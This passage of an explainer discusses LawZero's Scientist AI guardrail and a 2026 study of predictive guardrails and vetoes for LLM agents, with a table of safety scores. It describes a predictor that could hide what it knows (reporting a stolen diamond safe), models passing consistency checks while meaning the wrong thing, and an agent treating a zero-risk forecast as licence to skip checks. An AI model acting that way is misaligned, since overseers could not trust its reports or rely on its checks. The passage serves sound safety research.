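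The model could also be confident and wrong. In mathematics, "X is true" and "careful experts would accept X" almost always agree, so either meaning would fit the verified records. The two can differ on a political question or when someone deceives the experts. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said he had arguments against the meaning of the hidden statements drifting, but could not completely rule it out. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the same question as a fact and as a claim, and checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests would catch many failures, but a model that had learned "experts would accept X" could still pass wherever experts are consistent.

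The predictor might also have information that its answers don't reveal. In the vault example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, it could represent the theft internally and still report that the diamond is safe. Bengio argues that confident answers should become trustworthy as data and computation grow, although the predictor may answer "unknown" to questions it has worked out. This is tolerable for a guardrail, which can treat "unknown" as unsafe.

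The Explainer adds a further check. Its statements contribute to the prediction, so training penalises an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer. Whether "the diamond is in the vault" refers to the diamond or to what a person would conclude from the video still depends on the assumption about meaning. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem, because a network may encode beliefs that it cannot express in words. They argue that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it caused a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare. The strength of this argument depends on how strong the case is that C_bad and R_shell are small.

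The training data would include other people's experiments, the order in which events happened and a great deal of writing about causes. This evidence helps answer a further objection, that nobody can learn causes just by watching, because the barometer and the weather would move together in the records whichever one caused the other. When the evidence fits several causal models, P_n spreads its probability over them, as in the hospital example.

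Some questions will still need a new experiment. Bengio suggests that an agent built on the predictor could choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most, if the guardrail allows it. Reducing uncertainty can conflict with avoiding harm. The most informative experiment in the hospital would be to send patients home at random, which a good guardrail should block.

### Evidence from ordinary language models

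To test the design, LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data, Bengio said in May 2026. Its researchers also plan to fine-tune larger existing models and measure whether deception falls as training continues. Most of the open-weight models they have already tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. This makes it harder to tell whether the new training itself reduces ability.

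In September 2026, Lu and Bengio still described Scientist AI in terms of design requirements. In their example of how it might work, an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software then compares these estimates with fixed limits before anything runs. They recommended combining the predictor with independent checks, restricted permissions and monitoring.

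*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with ordinary language models as predictors. Four agents did digital office tasks with rules about tools, resources and information. In one condition, an agent could ask a copy of its own model what an action would lead to, then decide for itself what to do. In another, the system checked proposed actions and sent back those it predicted would break the rules. The table shows how well the agents kept to the rules, scored from 0 to 100.

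| Agent | No predictions | Optional predictions | Predictions with a veto | Change in task-completion score with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | −1.22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | −8.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | −4.66 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | +0.09 |

*The last column compares the veto with no predictions.*

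Letting agents ask for a prediction lowered the safety score by 3.41 points for Qwen and 1.87 for GLM, but raised it by 2.61 for GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.61 for Gemini. The agents asked in only 25% to 47% of tasks. They usually changed their action afterwards, but seldom to a safer one. In one case, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead without checking further.

The veto is closer to what LawZero proposes. It raised the safety score of all four agents but used about six times as many tokens as running them without predictions. On simulated household tasks, it increased the share of tasks completed safely only for Gemini, from 20% to 33%, and reduced it slightly or substantially for the others.

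Better safety scores did not always come from the content of the predictions, since an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.46 points, but its task-completion score fell by 10.49. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and task completion dropped to 13.7.

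More accurate information about the next step did not help either. The researchers ran each of Qwen's proposed actions in an isolated copy of the environment and reported the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because violations still occurred later in the task. In separate tests on recorded tasks, several models became much worse at identifying risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

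None of these predictors had Scientist AI's training, so the results can't show whether that training would make predictions more honest. They do suggest that using a predictor to veto actions is more dependable than using it to give advice. A fair test of LawZero's guardrail would compare it with one that blocks just as many actions without using any information about harm.
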